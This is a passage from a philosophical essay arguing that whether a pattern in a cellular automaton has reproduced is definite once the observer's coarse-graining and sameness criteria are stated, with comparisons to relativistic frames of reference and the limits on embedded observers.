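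However, the test ignores what the inputs are. One thermostat switches a heater on when the room is cold and off when it is hot. Another switches an air conditioner on when the room is hot and off when it is cold. If we pair "cold" with "hot" and "heater on" with "air conditioner on", all the rules match, so the two thermostats are equivalent. Yet they disagree about which rooms need attention. In the same way, a device that answers yes to gliders could be equivalent to one that answers yes to some other figure. To establish that two devices share the category "glider", someone has to give them the same inputs, and must therefore judge which inputs are the same. (Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents starts from observers who already agree about this.)

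Every observer seems to need another observer to check it. Wolfram notes that someone has to decide when a measurement has finished, and that this decision is another observation. He ends the regress with a "final arbiter", the mind that forms the final impression. But a mind is also a changing pattern in the world. Elshatlawy and colleagues instead forbid chains of observation that never settle, and allow each observer to refer to only a finite part of its own states. These restrictions keep their model consistent, but they don't show that a real observer can finish checking itself.

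A better reply is that the regress limits how fully observers can confirm their records but doesn't make the records wrong. The one-bit observer that starts at 0 makes a correct record even though it cannot establish that it started at 0. Likewise, a glider detector can work properly before anyone has compared it with another detector.

### Counts relative to a description

Observers who prefer different standards can still agree on many facts if they state their standards. Let V(h, c) be the number of copies in history h under a full set of choices c, which includes the coarse-graining, the sameness relation, the tolerance and the times to compare. An observer who prefers c₁ and one who prefers c₂ can each work out both V(h, c₁) and V(h, c₂). In the run that starts with one 0E0P metacell, an observer who follows the Life cells counts 13 births, and one who follows only the imitated automaton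 counts none. Given a record of the Life cells, either can use the other's procedure and get the other's count.

An observer can check a claim about copying only if they can compute the coarse-graining it uses. An observer who reads all five digits of a string can check a claim about the first three, but one who reads only the first three can't check a claim that depends on the other two. The procedure also has to finish, which rules out, for example, verdicts that depend on the exact Kolmogorov complexity of arbitrary strings, since no algorithm can compute it.

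Two observers who agree about c₁ on every grid they have tested might still mean different procedures by it and disagree on the next grid. No finite number of tests can exclude this. The same is true of two people who add numbers, yet few would conclude that sums have no correct answers. If the observers do disagree, either one has made a mistake or they have been using different procedures, each with its own definite result.

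Stating the choices doesn't make the result important. "According to table 1, the candle contains eight copies of 0110 at noon" is as easy to check as a count of bacteria. Observers can agree on both, but they need another reason to justify paying attention to the bacteria, such as the predictions that describing the world in terms of bacteria makes possible.

### The comparison with frames of reference

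Speed depends on a frame of reference, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Elshatlawy and colleagues suggest that a statement about one observer's measurement becomes objective once we add how to work out what any other observer would measure. Even a count can depend on the observer's motion. In the predicted Unruh effect, an accelerating detector registers particles where an unaccelerated observer would find none.

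But two observers in different frames can translate their measurements in both directions, whereas a coarse-graining usually discards information, so translation may work in only one direction or in neither. For example, the observer who reads five digits can work out what the observer who reads three sees, but not the reverse. If one observer counts the lit lamps and another looks only at the middle one, neither can generally work out what the other sees.

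Observers in different frames also have quantities on which they must agree. Suppose two flashes of light are 5 microseconds and 900 metres apart according to one observer. According to a second, who travels from the first flash to the other at 60% of the speed of light, they are 4 microseconds apart and happen in the same place. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond. If each observer calculates

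√((distance light travels in the time between the flashes)² − (distance between the flashes)²),

the first gets √(1,500² − 900²) and the second gets √(1,200² − 0²), both of which are 1,200 metres. There is no similar formula that turns 13 births and no births into a number of copies that both observers must accept. The observers do share the detailed history from which both counts come. But an embedded observer can never have a complete record of that history, because the record would have to include the observer.

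Finally, the laws of physics are the same in every inertial frame, so no inertial frame is better than another. Nothing similar holds for coarse-grainings. Some allow an observer to predict what happens next and others don't, and even the closed descriptions of a single automaton can follow different rules, as those of rule 146 do. The comparison with frames helps explain how a verdict can depend on the choice of description and still be definite, but it doesn't support the claim that all the choices are equally good.

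### No outside check does not mean no fact

The conclusion of the argument from embeddedness is that nobody can check a category from outside the world. To infer from this that there is no fact about whether a pattern reproduced, we would also have to assume that whatever nobody can check from outside is not a fact.

The theorems count against the premise that there are no facts beyond an observer's reach. Breuer's proof that an observer cannot distinguish certain states presupposes that those states are different. When the observer in the two-bit world is 1, the world is in either state 10 or state 11, although the observer cannot tell which. In the trap based on Wolpert's theorem, the number of gliders at noon is definite, but the device cannot predict it.

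The parity rule is another example. A cell's next state depends only on its two neighbours, not on the cell itself. If we colour the cells alternately black and white, each colour determines the next states of the other. A pattern that starts on black cells and a pattern that starts on white cells can therefore pass through each other without affecting each other. In the discussion of *Why does generalization work*, someone asks for a less trivial world in which two independent sets of patterns, each containing agents, share the same material. The parity rule is too simple to contain agents. But if an observer could live in one of its two halves, nothing it did would reveal how many copies the other half contained, although someone looking at the whole line could count them.

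An observer outside the world also has to choose what counts as a copy. A programmer who runs spreading activation on a computer can see every cell at every step, and can stop the run and start it again with one cell changed. None of the limits on embedded observers apply, but the programmer still has to decide whether the pattern is "1", which multiplies, or "010", which disappears at the first step. Being inside a world can prevent an observer from knowing its full history, but knowing that history would not remove the need to choose.
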